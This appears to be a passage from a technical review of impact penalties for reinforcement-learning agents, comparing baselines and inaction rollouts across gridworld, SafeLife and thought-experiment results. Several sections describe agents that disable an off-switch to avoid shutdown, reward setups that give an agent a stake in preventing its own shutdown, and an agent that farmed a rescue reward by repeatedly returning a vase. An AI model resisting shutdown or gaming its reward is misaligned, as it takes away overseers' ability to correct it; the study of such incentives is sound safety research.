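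Mistakes can push the penalty either way. If the model predicts a broken vase in one future only, the agent incurs a false penalty. If it predicts that vases never break, both futures look equally safe and the penalty misses the damage. Testing with a no-op won't reveal either mistake, since the two paths are identical however bad the model is. A more useful test is to stop the agent at random moments in the middle of its task, let it stand idle for $K$ steps, and compare what happens with the prediction. These idle periods also provide training data that the agent's normal work may lack. (For a car on a highway, the builder would have to run the safe default instead.)

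*Look Back* provides recent evidence on how far learned counterfactuals can be trusted, although it studies policy learning and doesn't test impact penalties. Its counterfactual world models predict how a recorded episode would have gone with different actions, whereas an ordinary world model predicts a new future from the current state. The agent uses the predicted returns to judge whether its actual choices were better or worse than the alternatives.

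The paper's bound on the bias from model error also depends on the training data. It shrinks with the square root of the number of training pairs but grows with roughly the square of the episode length. If episodes become twice as long, keeping the same bound takes about sixteen times as many pairs. The bound also grows when the simulated branches visit situations that were rare in training, which is a concern for inaction rollouts if the agent was rarely inactive during training.

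The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to an impact penalty, because the absolute value stops random errors from cancelling as they can in policy learning. However, if the model makes each rollout value wrong by at most $\eta$, the penalty for that auxiliary function is wrong by at most $2\eta$.

The experiments in *Look Back* are more encouraging. In one, several agents act at the same time and share a reward. Trying three alternative actions for each of ten agents in the real environment would take 31 interactions, including the original. Learned models reduce that to one.

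A second experiment uses the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. The researchers trained an ordinary world model on recorded play, then converted it into a counterfactual one by working out the random input that would reproduce each recorded frame. The counterfactual model's predictions kept the recorded obstacles in place much better, with a pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57 for the ordinary model. Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 3.3% for agents trained with true counterfactuals from the game and 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary model, though results varied widely between training runs.

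For an impact penalty, a builder could apply the same idea after an episode ends. If the record shows a lorry passing at step 40, a counterfactual model could put that lorry into both idle futures, and the agent would not be penalised for the lorry's timing. This works only for training, because an agent choosing its next action has no record of what comes next. The record also ends with the episode, so actions near the end have little recorded future.

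### Whether recent methods pay for rollouts

Several recent methods avoid the extra computation of rollouts by keeping the single-step comparison. The SafeLife penalty uses the learned Q-values of the chosen action and the no-op in the current state, so it needs no simulator. But Turner and colleagues themselves contrast the gridworlds, where side effects are immediate, with SafeLife, where chaos unfolds over time. Rollouts should matter more in SafeLife, but they would also be harder to compute there because it has too many states for a table and some boards have random events.

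Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, likewise compare an action's scores with those of a default action in the same state. Their penalty does not use a rollout.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes an agent whose penalty requires no simulated steps, despite the "self-imagination" in the title. The agent's imaginary worlds follow the same rules as the real one and differ only in their randomly generated rewards. The program learns a Q-function for each reward from the agent's real moves, without running the worlds separately. It then computes each penalty by comparing $Q_i(s,a)$ with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which takes two value estimates per random reward.

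The learning rule also takes little computation. It replaces a Q-value estimate only when the new estimate is higher, so estimates never go down. They rise towards the correct values in a deterministic world, but a single lucky outcome in a random world could leave an estimate permanently too high.

The paper tests this agent on grids of vats, some with a person trapped inside. A vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it, the trapped person stays put, and nothing else moves while the agent stands still. An inaction rollout would therefore repeat the same state at every step and return the same penalty as the single-step comparison, so leaving it out doesn't affect the agent in these tests. The omission could matter if a vat cracked when the agent hit it but burst ten steps later.

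## Testing whether rollouts remove the distortions

To test whether rollouts help, an environment needs a delayed effect that the agent gains something by causing. A vat that breaks as soon as the agent hits it fails the first condition. In the two main gridworld studies of these penalties, both from 2019, only one environment clearly meets both conditions. There, the agent with rollouts behaved well and the agent with the single-step comparison did not. A larger 2020 study used no rollouts.

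### Five gridworlds and seven agents

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In Damage, a human paces back and forth across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within two time steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before the shutdown.
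- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent can block it.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, or for rescuing the vase in Offset. A hidden score equals this reward minus 2 if the agent causes the side effect. Finishing without the side effect therefore scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and finishing with the side effect scores −1. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal before the shutdown, so the best it can do is leave the switch alone and score 0.

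Two of the seven agents, one without a penalty and one with the single-step comparison, learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. The other five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The auxiliary values for 30 random reward functions came from the single-step agent, which explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best current policy for another 2,000. Relative reachability used the reachability of each state instead. Its penalty was weighted at 0.2, to match earlier results, and the other penalties at $\lambda = 0.67$.

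| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise baseline, single-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Initial inaction baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
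| Starting state baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability (initial inaction, decreases only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The Offset and Interference grids test for distortions that a penalty introduces. The agent without a penalty passes both, since it has no penalty to lower by putting the vase back or blocking the pallet. The single-step agent also passes both, so the stepwise baseline removes offsetting and interference without rollouts. Rollouts account for at most one extra pass, in Correction.

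Rollouts also do not fix a poor baseline. Even with rollouts, the agent with the initial inaction baseline puts the vase back on the belt, and the agent with the starting state baseline blocks the pallet.

Rollouts weren't enough for Correction either. The agent penalised only for decreases runs the same simulations as the successful agent, but it still disables the switch because its rule counts staying on as a gain, which carries no penalty.

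### The off-switch sum

In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the only auxiliary function rewards staying on, and disabling the switch has a value of 250 at a discount factor of 0.996. The single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because the no-op has a value of 249. A rollout compares the 250 with the value after the shutdown, which is 0, so the penalty is 250.

(Taken literally, the example gives an even smaller single-step penalty. The agent is on during step 1 whichever action it picks, so if it disables the switch at step 2 it still collects 1 at every step. Both values are then 250 and the penalty is 0.)

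At step 2, one more no-op would turn the agent off, so the single-step comparison gives nearly the full penalty for disabling the switch then. The agent avoids this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier.

To see what this does to the agent's choice, we have to include the task reward, the scaling by the no-op's auxiliary value and the penalty of $\lambda$ for ending the episode. The following estimate leaves out the small penalties for ordinary moves and the discount on the task reward:

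| | Single-step comparison | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for disabling the switch | $0.67 \times 1/249 \approx 0.003$ | $0.67 \times 250/249 \approx 0.67$ |
| Penalty for ending the episode | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total | 0.33 | −0.34 |

Leaving the switch alone gives a total of 0, so the single-step agent does better by disabling it, and the rollout agent does better by letting the shutdown happen. This matches the results.

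The estimate also gives the weight above which each agent leaves the switch alone. For the single-step agent it is almost exactly 1, which matches Turner and colleagues' finding that this agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At those weights, the agent never finishes any task. For the rollout agent the threshold is about 0.5. If a designer lowered $\lambda$ to 0.4 to get more work out of the agent, disabling the switch would yield $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the agent should disable it despite the rollouts. Turner and colleagues varied $\lambda$ only for the single-step agent, so their results don't show how far below 0.67 it can go before the rollout agent disables the switch.

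The scaling term can also cause problems. The table uses the no-op's value one step ahead, which is 249. A builder who instead used the value at the end of the no-op rollout would be dividing by zero.

Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant interaction with the environment. In Correction the shutdown comes after two steps, so a rollout only has to run slightly longer than that. The result is little evidence about effects that take fifty steps. Naiff and Goel list getting a long enough window among the remaining problems with this kind of baseline.

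### A planner against a learner

The two agents with the full stepwise penalty differ in more than their use of rollouts. The single-step agent learned its behaviour from experience, whereas the rollout agent planned with a perfect model. Turner and colleagues kept the auxiliary values the same, but they didn't run a planner with a single-step penalty, which would be needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

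The mismatch probably doesn't matter much for Correction. Under the single-step penalty, disabling the switch is worth 0.33 and leaving it alone is worth 0, so a perfect planner would also disable it. Both agents pass in the other four grids, so there is no difference to explain.

Among the planners, the agents with the starting state baseline, the initial inaction baseline and the decreases-only rule each differ from the successful agent in a single design choice. The evidence that the baseline matters, and that penalising all change matters, is therefore better controlled than the evidence that rollouts matter.

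A pass in the table means that the agent reached the best outcome at suitable settings. For the single-step agent, Turner and colleagues also report the effects of unsuitable settings. In Options, the agent did best with a discount factor near 0.996. Lower discount factors made the auxiliary values depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so that merely moving incurred a large penalty, and higher ones made the values harder to learn. When $\lambda$ was small, the agent caused the side effect again.

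Turner and colleagues also expected that relative reachability would pass all five grids if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised all change. They inferred this from the other agents' results and did not run such an agent. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the study but omits the relative reachability row from the table and states the prediction as fact, though the prediction still rests on the same inference.

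### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues used a Q-learning agent in every condition in the 2019 version of their paper, so no planner confounds the comparison. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began with entirely random moves, made fewer of them over the first 9,000 episodes and made none in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the fault the environment tests for.

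Besides the Sushi and Vase environments, the experiments included Box, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent receives a reward of 50 for completing the task in each environment, and in Box it also loses 1 per move.

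For each penalty and environment, they chose the $\beta$ with the highest hidden performance, a measure of what the designer wants, over the last 100 episodes. The results therefore show whether any of the eight weights they tried worked, not whether a designer without access to that measure could have found one that did. Turner and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, because a single weight had to work on all five grids.

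In the table, the stepwise column always includes rollouts. "Discounted" means that a state counts as less reachable the longer the agent needs to get there.

| Environment | Penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase | Undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability, decreases only | pass | pass | pass |
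| Vase | Discounted unreachability; discounted relative reachability, decreases only | pass | fail | pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility, decreases only | pass | mixed | pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability or attainable utility, all change | pass | fail | pass |
| Box | Unreachability | fail | fail | fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

Unreachability fails in Box with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the far side of it and can't restore the earlier arrangement exactly, so both routes get the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Unreachability passes in Sushi with the starting state baseline, but only because the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is at its maximum either way and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

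An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in Vase and 0.8 in Sushi, but 0 in Box. Vase and Sushi, like Offset and Interference, mainly test whether a penalty makes the agent worse.

All the value-difference penalties (relative reachability and attainable utility) pass all three environments with the stepwise baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues used rollouts in every stepwise condition, so we can't tell from these results whether rollouts made a difference. A single-step comparison, without rollouts, would probably have passed the same environments. In Box, nothing moves unless the agent acts, so a rollout repeats one state and leaves the penalty unchanged. In Sushi, the dish advances whether or not the agent acts. In Vase, the agent could cause a delayed breakage by putting the vase back on the belt, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to.

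For the same reason, tests in these environments would not have revealed the misprint in the recursion, which makes delayed effects almost vanish from the penalty. An agent using the misprinted recursion could still choose the right route in Box, because the error multiplies every penalty there by the same factor and tuning $\beta$ would compensate. Reproducing all three results therefore does not show that the rollout code works.

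The off-switch task, which Krakovna and colleagues borrowed from Turner's group, could have shown whether rollouts make a difference. But their recursive rollouts need a deterministic world, so they ran only the other two baselines there. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when penalised only for decreases and left it alone when penalised for all change. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results and shows that an agent can pass the off-switch test without rollouts, although the initial inaction baseline also gives it a reason to put rescued vases back.

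(The way an environment implements shutdown matters too. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't hold in a related environment from the *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite, where an interruption freezes the agent in place and the episode continues.)

The two studies got different results with the starting state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' runs, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, which they think is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The difference may arise because only Turner and colleagues' agent simulated the future. In a rollout, doing nothing leads to shutdown, which is very far from the starting state, where the agent could attain a great deal. Disabling the switch keeps what the agent can attain close to what it could attain at the start. Without a rollout, the agent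 never compares the shutdown with anything. If that explanation is right, adding a rollout to the wrong baseline made the agent harder to switch off. But the agents also differ in how they plan and in their auxiliary functions, so the explanation is a guess.

### SafeLife without rollouts

In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied the attainable utility penalty to SafeLife, using the single-step comparison and a learned value network. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells and could move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it.

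They set four tasks. In three, the agent builds grey patterns on blue squares: an easy version, a version with more green cells to protect, and a version with spawners that add yellow cells at random. In the fourth, it removes red cells. For each task they generated sets of eight boards, usually four sets with five training runs on each, and tested each agent on the boards it had trained on. They tuned the settings only on the easy building task.

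The comparison that matters most is with PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without a penalty. The penalised agent used the same algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | 28% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

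On the task with spawners, the penalised agent also finished faster, taking 67% of the unpenalised agent's time. The agents trained for an extra million steps on the task with more green cells. There the penalised agent was slower, averaging about 780 steps an episode compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent.

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the task reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may hold for the best possible policy, but a learning agent rarely finds that policy. They suggest that the penalty may have worked as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to guide learning towards the task. If so, part of the improvement was unrelated to measuring impact.

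The 28% figure also varies between runs. In a separate sweep of settings on the same easy task, the default configuration caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised agent and earned 98% of its reward. Turner and colleagues' data suggest that results are sensitive to which boards the program generates.

In the sweep, raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary functions instead of one worked poorly, although more had been better in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this.

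They also tried an auxiliary reward that takes less compute, using a random weighting of the shrunken image instead of a trained encoder. It barely helped on most tasks. For the task with spawners, they report in one sentence that this agent did extremely poorly and in another that it matched the main agent on reward and removed 48% of the side effects. These statements contradict each other, so it would be unwise to rely on that result.

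Another agent was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting board. On side effects, it did about as well as the attainable utility agent on the easy building task and better on the two other tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward on all three. With spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing, because yellow cells kept appearing whatever it did.

Comparing with the starting board may work on the quieter boards because, when little else changes, counting changed cells is close to what the side-effect score measures. It could also work because it catches delayed damage. If a green pattern collapses fifty steps after the agent disturbs it, a comparison with the starting board records the loss when it happens, but a stepwise comparison misses it because its baseline already includes the disturbance. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

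It is also unclear why the single-step penalty left some side effects behind. Some may have been delayed damage that a rollout would have caught. The discount factor was 0.97, so a loss 100 steps ahead has only about 5% of its full weight in the auxiliary values, while SafeLife's score covers what happens on the board for 1,000 steps after the agent stops. But the value network may have been inaccurate, or one number per view may not have been enough to describe a board. A rollout would not fix either problem, because it relies on the same values.

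The single-step penalty was at least practical to compute. A training run took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the unpenalised agent.

### The comparison still to make

All of these results come from 2019 and 2020, and later experiments have not filled the gap they left in the evidence. In 2026, Overman and Bayati test a single-step penalty but not one with rollouts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, but it removes only terms of the reward.

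That ablation still shows what a single-step penalty does. On a grid where a vat stood in the agent's way, 3.8% of vats survived with the task reward alone and 99.5% with the penalty added. On a grid with a person trapped inside the vat, the penalty alone cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. The penalty worked as designed in both cases, since the unpenalised agent had rescued the person only by accident when it smashed the vat as a shortcut. A separate reward for helping the trapped person brought the rate back to 99.8%.

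Someone could directly compare the stepwise baseline with and without rollouts using *side effects penalties*, the software DeepMind released with Krakovna and colleagues' paper. Switching between the two versions changes one setting and doesn't affect the learning algorithm. The paper reports only the version with rollouts. None of the studies above makes the comparison, though others may have published it since.

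Running both versions on Sushi, Vase and Box would probably show nothing, for the reasons already given. The comparison needs a new grid. For example, a vase could block the shortest route, and the agent could clear the way by pushing it onto a belt that destroys it two steps later. Suppose the detour lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and a single auxiliary function tracks whether the agent can still save the vase. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty weight of $\beta$, the single-step penalty for using the belt is 0 and the rollout penalty is $0.81\beta$. The single-step agent should therefore use the belt at every weight, while the rollout agent should take the detour once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.2. On Krakovna and colleagues' list of trial weights, that includes 3 and above.

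Adding a second belt that carries the vase safely to a shelf would test whether the rollout agent avoids real damage or just avoids touching belts. Lengthening the dangerous belt one square at a time would then show how late an effect can arrive before the penalty is too small to change the agent's route. By the same calculation, at $\beta = 3$ the rollout agent should go back to using the belt once the vase takes eleven or more steps to break, because $3 \times 0.9^{11}$ is about 0.94, which is less than the cost of the detour.

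## Checking for delayed effects the agent has no reason to undo

With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for a delayed effect on the step that sets it in motion. This works well when the agent could have chosen a harmless step instead, but some tasks require a step that will cause damage unless the agent later prevents it. In a 2020 post, Victoria Krakovna argued that rollouts used with the stepwise baseline give the agent no reason to prevent that damage, because it has already incurred the penalty and preventing the damage doesn't cancel it.

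### The red light

In Krakovna's example, an agent must drive a car along a straight road from A to B and earns its reward at B. The car starts at rest and keeps a constant speed once the agent accelerates, so the no-op then means continuing down the road. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing after accelerating, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. The agent can also brake, wait and accelerate again.

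Suppose the difference between the two simulated futures counts as 1 if the car hits the pedestrian in only one of them, and ignore everything else, including where the car is. The penalties are then:

1. The agent accelerates. In the rollout from the moving car, nobody brakes and the car hits the pedestrian. In the baseline rollout the car never leaves A. The penalty is 1.
2. If the agent now carries on, its action is the no-op, so both futures contain the collision and the penalty is 0.
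3. If the agent brakes instead, the pedestrian survives in the actual future but not in the baseline. The penalty is 1 under a measure that penalises all change and 0 under one that penalises only decreases.
4. After braking, the agent waits for the pedestrian to cross and sets off again, at no further penalty.

Running the pedestrian over therefore costs 1 in total, while braking costs 2 or 1, depending on the measure. Where the totals are equal, the task reward decides, and a discounted reward is worth more to an agent that doesn't stop. (With rollout values at $\gamma = 0.9$, running the light costs 0.9 and braking costs 1.9 or 0.9, because the collision comes one step after the acceleration.)

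| Penalty | Run the light | Brake | Stay at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, single-step comparison, all change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, single-step comparison, decreases only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all change | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, decreases only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial inaction baseline | 1 at every step from the collision on | 0 | 0 |

Adding rollouts increases the penalty for both ways of reaching B by the same amount, so it can affect whether the agent sets off but not how it drives. Suppose the trip is worth 10 points without a stop and 9.9 with one. Running the light then yields $10 - \beta$, and braking yields $9.9 - 2\beta$ or $9.9 - \beta$. The agent hits the pedestrian if $\beta$ is below 10 and never leaves A if $\beta$ is above 10, so no weight makes it drive to B and stop at the light. The initial inaction baseline compares the road with one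 where the car stayed parked, so braking avoids the whole penalty, and any $\beta$ above 0.1 makes the agent stop at the light.

A default policy that stops at red lights would also fix this case. The rollout after accelerating would then contain no collision, and running the light would be the departure from the default. But the designer would have to think of red lights beforehand.

### The door left open

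*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* makes the same argument with a six-state model. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house and breaks it. The agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door on the way out. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty.

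Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for the podcast AXRP (2021), called the door example an improved version of his own test case, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes its surroundings. People would want the agent to clean up the pollution, but under the stepwise baseline it soon becomes part of what happens by default.

A reviewer can look for such cases without running an agent. The reviewer lists the steps the task requires and works out what each would cause if the agent did nothing afterward. If a step would cause damage, the reviewer adds up the penalties for two complete plans, one that prevents the damage and one that doesn't. Unless the plan with prevention has a lower total penalty, the penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent the damage.

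### Why one baseline can't tell good undoing from bad

Krakovna and colleagues explain that the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because each transition is penalized only once, and undoing its effects later does not remove that penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty continues for as long as the world differs from the one where the agent never acted, so the agent can end it by undoing the difference.

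A stepwise penalty removes the agent's reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but also its reason to shut a door it has opened. Both actions are offsetting, as is braking, which undoes acceleration. Whether people want an effect undone depends on its role in the task. The agent took the vase off the belt to save it, whereas it opened the door only to get to the shop, and the draught is an unwanted side effect. Neither baseline accounts for this difference, so the stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of undoing and the initial-state baseline encourages both.

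Krakovna had once thought the stepwise baseline clearly better, but told AXRP that she no longer thinks it a good idea.

Some commenters on the post looked for a remedy in other parts of the penalty. Stuart Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed a need for more knowledge of what things mean, because a dead pedestrian is bad while a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo any delayed effect it sets up, including those on pigeons. The deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters, and hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

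Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar penalties, doubted that counting options could reproduce how people value a human, some pigeons and some cats. Krakovna agreed that a penalty probably can't do without knowledge of what people value, but thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. That seems right about the pigeons, but it doesn't solve the red light example. In the arithmetic above, counting the collision as 100 instead of 1 makes the penalty 100 for running the light and 200 or 100 for braking.

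Adam Shimi suggested comparing both options with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive, so that hitting them would count as a larger impact than braking. Alexander Turner liked that baseline but saw a serious drawback. An agent that is on now, and could stay on, would incur a large penalty for letting anyone switch it off.

### Paying for every state in which the task stays done

Krakovna's preferred fix in the post was to return to the initial inaction baseline and use the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The agent would earn 1 point in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt.

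Suppose that, once the vase has broken in the baseline, an intact vase incurs a penalty of $\beta$ at each step. With a single reward for the rescue, putting the vase back avoids this penalty and loses nothing. With the new reward, putting it back also loses 1, so the agent leaves the vase alone if $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ is above 1, the agent had no reason to rescue the vase in the first place. In this simple case, the new reward therefore works for every $\beta$ at which the agent would rescue the vase.

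The old reward had another fault, which supports the view that it caused the trouble. In the first version of the environment, the agent took the vase off the belt, put it back and took it off again, collecting the reward each time. Krakovna told AXRP that the fix was a hack that keeps a vase put back on the belt ahead of the agent, so the agent can never catch up with it.

Lindner and colleagues give three objections to the repair:

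- States that follow the completed task can have side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless. (An agent that earns points for as long as a vase stays whole might lock everyone out of the room.)
- Many tasks have no state that counts as done, because the reward arrives bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point per step for ever is worth 100 points.

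Filan also pointed out that if an AI system invents a cure for cancer, the people it saves go on to do many things, and a designer can't list all of those consequences in a reward function. Under the initial inaction baseline, whatever the designer leaves out still counts as a difference from the world without the agent. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and wasn't sure it was feasible.

This problem gets worse the longer the agent runs, because the agent is always compared with a world where it never did anything. Krakovna noted that this world drifts further from the real one over time and becomes less relevant to it.

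### Restarting the comparison at each reward

If the designer can't write such a reward function, the post suggests a hybrid that uses the initial inaction baseline but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the comparison restarts with the vase safe and the agent has no reason to put it back. The shopper gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so until then the comparison is still with a house whose door is shut, and shutting the door lowers the penalty.

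A newsletter summary of the post described this as comparing with the last rewarded state itself. Krakovna corrected the summary because the program has to apply no-ops from that state onwards. Without them, the comparison uses a starting state baseline, which brings back the interference problem.

The hybrid still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. An agent with several errands might leave the door open and earn its first reward before the wind picks up. Without a rollout, the open door would become part of the new baseline. A rollout makes the agent incur the penalty for the vase at the restart, and the prospect of that penalty gives it a reason to shut the door before it collects the reward. After the restart, however, it is back in the position of the driver approaching the red light, with no reason to go home and shut the door.

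So the repair depends on rewards being rare, and the post assumes a sparse reward with no extra terms to guide learning. If a reward arrives at every step, the comparison restarts at every step, and the hybrid is just the stepwise baseline. This can happen by accident in an environment like Box, which subtracts 1 point per move, if the program restarts on any non-zero reward.

Speaking to AXRP a year later, Krakovna mentioned restarting the comparison when the agent completes a task or sub-task, but said "this all feels a bit hacky".

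### Restoring the Markov property

Unlike the initial inaction baseline, the stepwise baseline preserves the Markov property, which means that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning rely on this property. The initial inaction baseline breaks it because the reward also depends on how many steps have passed. For example, an intact vase on the floor matches the baseline at step 3, when the baseline's vase is still whole on the belt, but differs from it at step 10, when that vase has broken.

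A builder can add a clock to the state, but this makes the table larger. With 20-step episodes, the room with ten vases would have 512,000 states instead of 25,600. The post proposes two alternatives.

One option is to sample a single state from the inaction rollout that begins at the start of the episode and use it as the baseline throughout. This can bring interference back. Suppose the human eats the sushi a quarter of the way through the rollout, so a quarter of the possible baseline states still contain the dish. Under a measure that penalises only decreases, letting the human eat is penalised in those cases, while taking the dish away never is. A measure that penalises all change still favours letting the human eat, because it penalises taking the dish away in the other three quarters of cases. Krakovna concludes that a Markovian version of the initial baseline can meet all the criteria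 if the reward is well specified, but that looks too strong for this version.

The other is to calculate one penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's own policy with an inaction rollout. In the red light example, this correctly penalizes running the light more than braking, because only the first policy's rollout includes the collision. But a commenter, Flo, objected that the penalty then depends on the agent's complete policy, and didn't see how that would make standard algorithms easier to apply. Krakovna answered that the program needn't consider every possible rollout. It could pick a random number $N$, simulate both policies for $N$ steps and compare where they end up. That saves computation, but the penalty on the first step still depends on what the agent will do later, so the method suits a planner that compares whole policies better than an agent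 that learns step by step.

### Asking what the task caused

Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved and suggest looking for a new baseline in the causal structure of the task. Given a graph of what causes what, the program would find everything that follows from the goal state, prevent the agent from disturbing those things, and let the agent offset anything else. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must leave it alone. The draught comes from opening the door, not from arriving at the shop, so the agent may stop it.

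The rule would fail in Filan's power plant example. The goal is a running plant, and pollution follows from it, so the rule would protect the pollution. A task can cause effects people don't want, and telling these apart from the effects they do want takes some knowledge of human preferences. The proposal also needs the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

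### Considering future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, published three months after Krakovna's post, argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. For example, a broken vase matters because somebody may later ask for flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task, which the program draws at random from all possible goal states.

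On its own, that reward would make the agent snatch the sushi, since a future task might involve sushi. The baseline policy filters such tasks out. After $T$ steps, the agent is in state $s_T$ and the baseline policy, run from the start of the episode, is in $s'_T$. The program then imagines two agents heading for the same goal, one from each state, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. If they need $n$ and $n'$ steps in a deterministic world, the future task is worth

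$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

If the goal is to put flowers in the vase, which takes three steps from the baseline state, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the task is worth 0.97 if the agent can do it equally fast, and nothing if the agent has broken the vase. A goal of putting the sushi on a shelf is impossible from the baseline state because the human has already eaten the sushi, so $n'$ is infinite and the task is worth nothing whatever the agent does.

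The paper also defines an extra reward as giving the agent a reason to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy scores higher from the starting state than the baseline policy does. In a deterministic world the filtered reward never gives the agent such a reason, because $\max(n, n')$ is at least $n'$, so no policy can earn more than the $\gamma^{n'}$ that the baseline policy earns.

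Random events complicate this check. If there is a 10% chance that a human will walk in and knock over the vase, the agent should let the vase break in those cases and leave it whole in the others. The paper suggests comparing futures that share a random seed. Outside a simulator, this method has the same limits as the common random numbers used for rollouts.

In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline:

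$$\min\big(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\big) = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0\big)$$

The last term is the familiar penalty, and the agent can't influence $\gamma^{n'}$, which depends only on the baseline. The stepwise baseline, however, starts from the agent's own previous state, so with it the agent can raise $\gamma^{n'}$ by taking the sushi off the belt early.

The paper follows Krakovna's post on offsetting. It uses the initial baseline, so the agent has a reason to shut the door, and it relies on the task reward to protect the effects people wanted. The door example needs no rollouts because the vase breaks before the agent reaches the shop. If the wind came an hour later, the method could miss the damage. The imagined agent with a vase-related goal would hurry home and shut the door in time, so the vase would still count as available. A rollout from the final state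 would reveal the damage, and the hybrid baseline in Krakovna's post includes one.

The experiments compare this method against giving the agent no extra reward and against rewarding it for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In this Vase grid, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the Soko-coin grids, boxes stand between the agent and the coins it must collect.

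| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
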